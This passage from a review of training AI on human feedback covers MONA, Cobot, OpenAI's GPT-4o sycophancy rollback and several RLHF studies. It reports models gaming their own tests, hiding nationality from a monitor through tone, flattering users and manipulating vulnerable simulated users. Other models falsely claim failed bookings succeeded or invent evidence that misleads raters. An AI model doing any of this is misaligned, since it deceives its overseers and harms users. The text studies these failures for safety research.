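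The researchers split each recorded episode into single steps before making the usual training update, so a reward for one step never reinforces an earlier action. If an agent prepares a trick at step 1 that earns reward at step 2, that reward doesn't encourage the preparation. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as the preparation itself doesn't look better than honest work.

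Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if its action can affect the variable and the variable can affect what the agent is maximising. An ordinary learner therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the current forecast. The MONA agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about its current step.

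They also prove that an agent with this short horizon can still be competent. If F equals the future value of acting perfectly from then on, MONA finds the best possible policy. If F equals the future value of letting a given expert take over, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume that R is the correct measure of success.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for a problem, and a second copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness but not thoroughness. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for long code. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They told the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems to show improvement.

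After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner had found the flaw. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent, trained on the same scores, wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward than the ordinary learner but did better on hidden tests written in advance. This held across ten runs of each method.

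Filan questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. He argued that a trivial test is still correct, so a judge who scores only correctness should score it as highly as a thorough one, and MONA would then have no reason to avoid it. Lindner agreed that the judging model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions did not mention them, and said that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He thought this bias was realistic, because a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd. The result therefore depends partly on the judge favoring thorough tests. But the ordinary learner had the same judge and still cheated, so the difference between the two agents comes from cutting off later rewards.

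In the second environment, the model first summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses did so only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1, so an honest agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

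The ordinary learner scored well above 0.4, and the monitor almost never flagged it. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary learner's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

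This result is good evidence that rewards from a later step can teach hidden signalling, but not that the monitor caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary learner still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

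The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. Each box earns 1 point, so an agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. The forecast F came from a formula based on a policy that does the task properly. Agents that looked only one step ahead never learned to block the camera, while agents with long horizons did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for neural-network agents from result files released by the original team. The ordinary learner's final cheating rate was 91.5%. The MONA agent's was 0%, and it showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

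The simple grid let the researchers vary the forecast and the horizon. Adding random errors to F made short-sighted agents fail the task more often. A somewhat longer horizon restored their performance, and even with large errors some horizons gave good results without cheating. Longer horizons were safe when the trick needed more boxes, but in practice nobody would know in advance how many steps the shortest trick takes. The researchers also started one set of MONA agents from a policy that always cheated, and the agents unlearned the trick, which shows that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering it.

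A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling through the size of their opening bids, but always went back to competing, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

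### The price of a short horizon

MONA agents earned less of the reward that the researchers measured during training, which is almost inevitable because they do not maximise its total. In the coding task this did no harm, since the reward they missed came from worthless tests. But MONA agents can also miss good strategies when the overseer can't see why they are good. For example, a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn AlphaGo's surprising move, because a human overseer would have expected it to be a mistake.

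For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. They intended MONA for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. None of their experiments included a task where the best strategy was beyond the overseer's understanding, so the experiments do not show how much performance MONA would lose on such tasks.

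### When forecasts follow outcomes

A developer might try to recover some of the lost performance by basing the overseer's forecasts on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a separate copy of the model that was not being trained, letting that copy decide on the loan, and using the outcome as approval for the summary. The MONA agent soon learned to slant its summaries by nationality, because the slant influenced the other copy's decisions. The agent was still myopic, but the approval it received now contained information about the later outcome.

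Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in reality or in a simulator, and uses the result.
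5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer uses the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

Most of the main experiments used the second method. The third can go wrong even if no one completes the plan. For example, in the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the slant in a summary, correctly predict a high score, and push up the approval without telling the overseer why.

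Heath, an independent researcher, began testing MONA with a learned model as the overseer. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples from Camera Dropbox, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. The result shows that a poor overseer can leave a MONA agent unable to do its task most of the time, but it doesn't show whether cheating would return with longer training.

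### What one approved step can still hide

Neither method protects against a single action that deceives the judge, such as a chatbot reply that flatters the user. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty on long code discouraged this, but MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, and advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. A very capable agent might do serious harm even in a short step, and they do not know how small the steps would have to be.

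An overseer's mistakes can also reintroduce long-term plans. Filan raised this objection with Lindner, citing a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, who had also worked on decoupled approval. Suppose an AI is writing a book and its overseer approves each paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a bestseller and fails to notice that the text is becoming propaganda for AI, approval will encourage the propaganda one paragraph at a time. This can happen even though no reward flows back from later steps, because the error is in the overseer's forecast. Decoupled approval has the same weakness, since its proof takes the supervisor's true opinion as the standard of success.

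Across the two projects' main experiments, feedback came from language models, a network trained on the true reward, and a formula, but never from a person. The experiments therefore support Christiano's claim about incentives much better than they support his hope that overseers will judge well.

The theorems also describe only what training encourages. A model might pick up a goal from its earlier training and pursue it over many steps, even though approval doesn't reward this. It might also find the first half of a trick because that half happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to find a dangerous strategy by accident than by optimising for it, but they do not claim that MONA makes such accidents impossible.

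## Systems trained on the ratings of their own users

Feedback came from programs in the decoupled approval and MONA experiments, and from people in the TAMER and COACH experiments. Those people had agreed to train something and usually had instructions. Users of a product, by contrast, choose what to rate and when, and nobody tells them what a rating is supposed to mean. In 2000, researchers had a learner take feedback from such users in an online chat world. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on its users' ratings.

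### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world set in a mansion, where people type commands to talk, move around and hug each other. From September 1999, a program called Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held 5 to 20 users. At first it only responded to people, for example by telling them whom they interacted with most. From 10 May to 10 October 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let it act on its own initiative and learn from users' reactions (*Cobot*, 2001). Peter Stone, one of the team, later created TAMER with Knox.

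Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- Stay silent.
- Start a topic (four actions): announce that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or politics section of the Boston Globe.
- Start a "roll call" (two actions), a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot took its text from something a user had just said.
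- Comment on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet".
- Introduce two users who had not yet interacted in front of it.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also counted some commands people already used on each other, such as "hug" for praise and "spank" for criticism, but gave them less weight. It credited all feedback to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently, although users were sometimes reacting to something else it had said. Unlike TAMER, it then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions.

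Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of everyone present. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) give three reasons for this design in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*. Users had different preferences. Feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 events a month, and a single policy would have had to learn from it that it mattered who was in the room. Separate policies also stopped a few enthusiasts from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else.

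In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. 218 users gave 20 or fewer events, and only 15 gave 50 or more. For most users, the policy Cobot learned was close to random. The exceptions were users who had strong preferences and kept giving feedback. "User M", who supplied 594 of the events, liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% at random. "User S" gave only 69 events but preferred comments about the room, and their share of Cobot's choices for S rose from 11% to 38%. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these users' preferences when they arrived and back when they left.

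Cobot's average reward fell during the experiment, which would usually count as failure. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Novelty wears off, so an action that amuses people at first can later irritate them, and satisfied users stop giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less praise and less criticism over time, even though Cobot had learned what they wanted. This resembles the fading praise that COACH relies on, but the records don't show whether the two users were satisfied or bored.

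Cobot could do little harm with what it learned, because none of its nine actions could flatter a particular person, give bad advice or conceal a mistake. At worst, it would start a great many roll calls to please User M. A chatbot that writes its own sentences has far more ways to win approval, including these three.

### The GPT-4o update

Between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version,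 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of the fault within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, dated 2 May, gives a broader explanation. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

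OpenAI therefore treats the ratings as one of several contributing causes. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account describes a test in which the company removed the changes one at a time.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, released the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because, if people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will probably also do well on a test of whether people like it.

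Most of the changes OpenAI promised concern testing. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception, invented facts or a flawed personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, and pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

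In its first account, OpenAI promised to change the feedback itself by giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users' later judgements may be better informed, because they have seen how the advice turned out. But a system trained on those judgements could also score higher by gradually changing what satisfies the user, as could any learner that maximises the sum of future judgements. OpenAI also said that no single default personality could suit everyone and that users would be able to choose among several. Cobot had gone further by learning a separate policy for each person.

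### A trial that changed only one signal

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so the effect of user ratings can't be separated from the rest. A trial at Meta comes closer to isolating that effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama language model that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot attach these to about one message in a thousand, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict them. Training also rewarded all three versions for helpfulness and safety. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

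| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, but the hearts come from real users. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both optimised versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

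In the Atari experiments, agents exploited reward models that mispredicted human judgement. In this trial the predictions were broadly right, since users did give more hearts, but hearts are a poor measure of help. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 removed the obvious repetition and kept about a third of the gain in hearts. The trial did not measure sycophancy directly.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, advises against training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and reward the final answer, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. This is the credit assignment problem again, because the question that made a good answer possible gets no credit. Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. And since the share of positive ratings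 differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, the predictor can be accurate by relying on the type of conversation instead of the quality of the response.

After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predicted ratings only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses. This gives the ratings less influence but may not remove the problem. Han and colleagues also trained their model by repeatedly selecting the best of four candidates, and the model still learned to say goodbye.

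### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Raters need only a slight taste for agreement to produce a very agreeable model. Suppose they choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two replies then differ in reward by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. If β is the strength of this penalty, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is:

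π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) · exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that originally chose each reply half the time agrees 88% of the time after training. With β = 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. Agreement rises even though the raters' preference stays the same, because the optimiser applies that preference every time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for this effect as mostly observational. Studies had found that some kinds of sycophancy grew after training on human preferences, but it was often unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or the two together were responsible. The paper traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then amplifies sycophancy. It proposes preventing training from increasing how often the model agrees with the user's stance, while otherwise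 keeping the new policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. This remedy targets agreement, but a model can also win a user's approval in other ways.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied some of these other ways. They could not ethically expose vulnerable people to such a system, so language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations that the simulated users had rated as especially good or bad. They built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn a good rating:

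| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Advice that led to a pleasant experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

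Before this training, the model behaved well except for some lapses in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking setting, users could not see the error message, so they could not check the claim they were judging. Christiano's critics had warned that an agent would find such blind spots in its judge.

Few real people would praise a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users giving such praise. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Cobot had similarly learned which users liked roll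 calls. Whether learning individual tastes is dangerous depends on what a system can do with them.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when all users were exploitable, and no change when only 2% were. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm. Williams and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

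These experiments show what training can produce when ratings are exploitable, but not how many real users give such ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The harm appeared even though the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. It was not much greater in exploratory runs of up to ten steps, but training was unstable, so those runs are weak evidence about what a better long-horizon method would learn.

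### Raters who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people, though they were paid raters, not users. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained each model with a substitute for human judgement. For the question task, they used either a general reward model based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots or one trained on ratings of arguments in this task. For the programming task, they used whether the code passed the two simplest available tests.

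Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters also became worse at judging:

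| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test a rater wrote.

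Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in this study's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models were not given the passages. The model could rarely work out the right answer, and its reward did not depend on checking answers against the passage, so it could improve only by sounding convincing. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll had helped lead the work on simulated users, but they doubt that the study shows how often that happens in normal training.

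Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, gave the full passages to both the reward model and the language model, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the language model's passages and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not return, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

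*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from members of the team it criticizes, who defend their set-up as realistic. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that people with little time don't check long sources. This describes some raters fairly, but the original paper did not mention the shortened passages, and a developer who noticed them would probably fix them. The dispute fits Christiano's condition that an overseer needs the evidence relevant to a decision, since training for approval made the model more accurate when the full passage was available.

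The critics repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not run a new study with human raters. The programming result has held up better. In that experiment, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. The model was also rewarded for passing simple tests much like those people later used to judge it. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

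## The assumptions of the two lines of work compared

All four designs in this table train an agent on people's judgements, but they make different assumptions about the judge, the judgement and the learner.

| | TAMER | COACH | 2017 method | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges, and with what help | A trainer who reacts within seconds, alone | A trainer who reacts within seconds, alone | Mostly paid contractors, who take three to five seconds per comparison and have brief instructions | An overseer who can reflect at length, with computers, staff and AI assistants |
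| What the person judges | Recent actions | Recent actions, or a longer sequence | Pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds | Any available action, taken or not |
| How the learner reads the signal | As the value of an action | As the advantage over its current policy | As the sum of the rewards in each clip | As an opinion of the action, all things considered |
| Learner's horizon | One judgement | One judgement, or many with long traces | Many steps | One judgement |
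| Whether the judge's standard may shift | Yes, so recent feedback should count more | Yes, it rises as the learner improves | No, one reward function explains all choices | Yes, better overseers should replace weaker ones |
| Whether the learner can influence the judge | Not considered | Not considered | Not modelled, though continuing feedback exposes some tricks | A central worry |
| Why the designers wanted feedback | Fast teaching by people who can't program | Robots that non-programmers can train like animals | Goals that are hard to write down, at an affordable cost in human time, with safety as a motive | Safety |

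### One decision rule, two kinds of judge

TAMER and an approval-directed agent both take the action with the highest predicted rating and ignore later ratings, but they differ in the person who gives the rating.

As the can robot example showed, a myopic learner leaves it to the judge to predict whether an action will turn out well. That takes a moment's thought in Tetris, but it could take a research project for a decision whose effects appear years later. The assistants and long reflection in Christiano's proposal are therefore essential. Without them, his rule produces an agent only as far-sighted as a person's first reaction. TAMER's results are good evidence that the rule works when a quick judge can see far enough ahead, but they provide little evidence about harder decisions.

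Knox and Stone chose myopia for practical reasons and saw the burden on the trainer as a drawback, so they would have reason to try a longer horizon as agents became better at planning. Christiano's argument for a short horizon would instead become stronger, because better planners would be more able to arrange for favourable judgements later.

Both designs allow the judge's standard to change. TAMER has to adapt to trainers whose standards drift, whereas Christiano wants the standard to change because bootstrapping is meant to produce a better overseer at each stage.

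### The same author, a different objective

Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper, but its agents do not follow his 2014 rule. They are trained to maximize the sum of predicted rewards over time, so the agent itself has to look ahead. It can therefore discover strategies that no contractor foresaw, but it also has the incentive that approval direction was meant to remove, to accept a worse judgement now in return for better ones later. The formula for predicting the contractors' choices gives every step in a clip equal weight, which Christiano and colleagues say could be read as assuming that people don't care when in the clip things happen.

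How far ahead such an agent looks depends on the length of a step as well as the discount factor. In the prosthetic arm experiment, the discount factor was 0.99 and a step lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one. The 2017 Atari agents also used 0.99 but made about 15 decisions per second, so a reward one second away counted for 86%, one ten seconds away for 22%, and one a minute away for almost nothing. Their horizon was much longer than TAMER's single step, but far too short for the long-term scheming that worries safety researchers.

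The contractors' instructions did not always separate what happened in a clip from what was likely to happen next. If a character had died before a clip began, contractors were to treat the clip as "purely average play", which sounds more like giving it an advantage of zero than counting its rewards. The people who favoured coming close to overtaking in Enduro were also judging what was likely to happen next, and an agent that adds up such judgements can count the same success twice.

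### What a choice between two clips means

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of such choices. Both of TAMER's creators were on the team. In the "partial return" account, which the 2017 method uses, people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In the "regret" account, they tend to prefer the clip that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour:

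regret = V\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

Here V\* is the value of a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other two steps away. Both earn −2, so the partial return account predicts no preference. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. Most people would presumably choose the first.

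In a deterministic environment, this formula equals the negative of the sum of the advantages in the clip. These advantages compare each action with the best policy, whereas those in COACH compare it with the learner's current policy. A step that is only partly right therefore always counts against a clip, but under COACH's assumptions a trainer would praise a beginner for it. The user study by MacGlashan and colleagues supports COACH's assumption for ratings of single steps, but it doesn't refute the regret account of comparisons. A trainer's rising standard has no effect on the choice between two clips if it lowers both ratings equally.

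When outcomes depend on chance, the full regret model uses the advantages directly, so its preferences depend on the quality of the decision rather than on luck. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 points half the time. The gamble is worth taking if it wins 11 points the other half of the time, but not if it wins 9. A person who always picks the better outcome ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so those choices can't teach the agent whether to gamble. A person who judges decisions prefers the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe option in the second. Christiano similarly advised rating a crossing of the bridge by what Arthur knew rather than by whether the bridge held.

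Knox and colleagues tested which account fits real people by recruiting workers online and teaching them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, leaving 1,812 choices by 50 people.

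The regret model gave the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for tossing a coin (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Neither model predicted individual choices well. The difference between them mattered more when agents learned from few choices. With between about 18 and 90 choices, agents trained with the regret model reached near-perfect play more often than those trained with partial return, but with about 180 or more, both always did.

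This result comes from one game, and the researchers had taught the players exactly what every event was worth and what the van should achieve. The 2017 contractors had learned less about their tasks and were instructed to consider only what they saw happen. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. The right account may therefore differ between projects.

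### When the learned "reward" is an advantage

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge by regret but the learning method assumes partial return. Both accounts predict a choice between two clips by adding up a function g over the steps of each clip and comparing the sums. Under partial return, g is the reward, and under regret, it is the optimal advantage, which is the advantage measured against the best policy. The 2017 procedure fits g to people's choices, so if they judge by regret, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, which the agent then treats as a reward.

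This would do no harm if the estimate were perfect. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and all worse actions have negative ones. The highest possible total is therefore 0, which an agent reaches by taking the best-rated action at each step. It behaves the same whether it adds up later scores or ignores them, whatever the discount factor. The mistake can even speed up learning, because an action's immediate score already reflects its later consequences. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Q-learning improved faster with the estimated advantages than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the 2017 method works so well despite an assumption that fits people poorly. An agent could get the same result more simply by always taking the action with the highest score, as TAMER does.

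In practice the estimate is not perfect, and one error can't be corrected by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences, so they leave open a constant that someone could add to every step. The corridor from the TAMER section shows how much this constant can matter. Suppose a reward model has learned the trainer's feedback there, +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left. Now subtract 0.75 from every step:

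| | Learned reward | After subtracting 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Step right | 1 | 0.25 |
| Step left | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Clip A: right, right | 2 | 0.5 |
| Clip B: right, left | 0.5 | −1 |
| Difference between A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Predicted chance that a person prefers A | 82% | 82% |
| Going to the goal, discount factor 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| Looping forever, discount factor 0.99 | 25.4 | −49.6 |

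Both columns fit people's choices equally well because the subtraction lowers every two-step clip by the same 1.5 points. But each round trip of the loop earns 0.5 points with the original numbers and loses 1 point with the new ones, so a far-sighted agent loops forever in the first case and walks to the goal in the second. A myopic agent goes right in both cases because right scores 1.5 points more than left. TAMER and approval-directed agents avoid this problem because they are also myopic.

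Subtracting a large constant from every reward is an unsafe remedy because it encourages an agent to finish quickly in any way it can. For example, a delivery van might be ten steps from its destination and one step from a sheep, with the task ending when it reaches either. If the reward is −1 for an ordinary step, 50 for arriving and −50 for hitting the sheep, driving to the destination is worth −9 + 50 = 41 and hitting the sheep is worth −50. Subtracting 15 from every step changes these totals to −109 and −65, so the van hits the sheep.

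Knox and colleagues tested how often such effects changed behaviour, using 90 small grid worlds and simulated judges who followed the regret model. In 75 of 1,080 runs, an agent that added up the learned scores performed differently from one that took the highest-scoring action. In 73 of these runs, the highest total score available from any loop predicted which agent would do better. If this total was positive, the agent that added up scores never finished, which helped only if the task was best continued forever. If it was negative, that agent always tried to finish.

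One way to determine the constant is to let clips run past the end of a task and fix the reward there at 0. In the corridor, a person could compare clip A with a clip that starts in state 2, steps right to the goal and stays there for one step. With the original numbers, the totals are 2 and 1, and the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. After the subtraction, the totals are 0.5 and 0.25, and the chance is 56%. The predictions now differ, so people's choices can help decide between the two versions. In the grid worlds, adding such clips moved the learned score of the best action closer to 0, but not all the way.

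Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 mainly by removing episode endings, although their aim was to keep endings from revealing information about the task. They hid the ends of Atari games and penalized robots for falling instead of ending the episode. Without endings, subtracting 0.75 from the reward at every step lowers every plan's total by the same 75 points at a discount factor of 0.99, so the best plan stays the same. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero. Knox and colleagues suspect that other researchers may make all episodes the same length partly because the partial return model performs so badly otherwise.

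### Chatbots with a discount factor of 0

The developers of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and several other language models between 2019 and 2023 used the 2017 approach with one important change. They fitted a reward model to comparisons of single responses, then trained the language model to maximize the score of each response separately, ignoring later turns of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to a discount factor of 0, which they say the developers did not explain. If the scores were ordinary rewards, training should maximize their sum over a conversation. The comparisons can't be used to determine how much later turns should count, because each covers only one response.

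The regret account explains this choice. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, and a rater must choose between a confident guess and a request for clarification. A rater who considers only what the user gets now may prefer the guess, while one who considers the rest of the conversation may prefer the request because it will lead to a better answer. The second rater's score already includes that later benefit, so it makes sense for the model to maximise that score one response at a time.

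The discount factor of 0 applies between responses. Within a response, a language model chooses tokens one at a time, and its training algorithm may treat this as a multi-step task with a single reward at the end. A person reacts only after the response is complete, so Knox and colleagues treat the whole response as one action.

On this reading, the best-known descendants of the 2017 method have returned to the rule that TAMER and Arthur share, learning to give the response with the best predicted judgement. But an ordinary rater falls well short of the overseer Christiano described, and the term "optimal advantage" can overstate what raters provide. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when they lack expertise. The reward model learns how good raters think a response is, which is their approval.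 If raters can't tell a real grasp from a hand in front of an object, interpreting their choices as advantages doesn't help.

Calling the score an advantage doesn't change the existing training code, but it matters if developers want a chatbot to learn from whole conversations. If they add up scores that already include raters' forecasts, an arbitrary constant in the scores could determine whether the model prolongs conversations or cuts them short. Learning a true reward from regret-based choices would avoid this, but the known method has to re-estimate the best behaviour every time the reward model changes, which is hard for a large language model. MONA keeps the short horizon and uses what David Lindner, in the interview with Filan, called "forward-looking" feedback. Overseers explicitly give the forecasts that chatbot raters may already be including in their scores.
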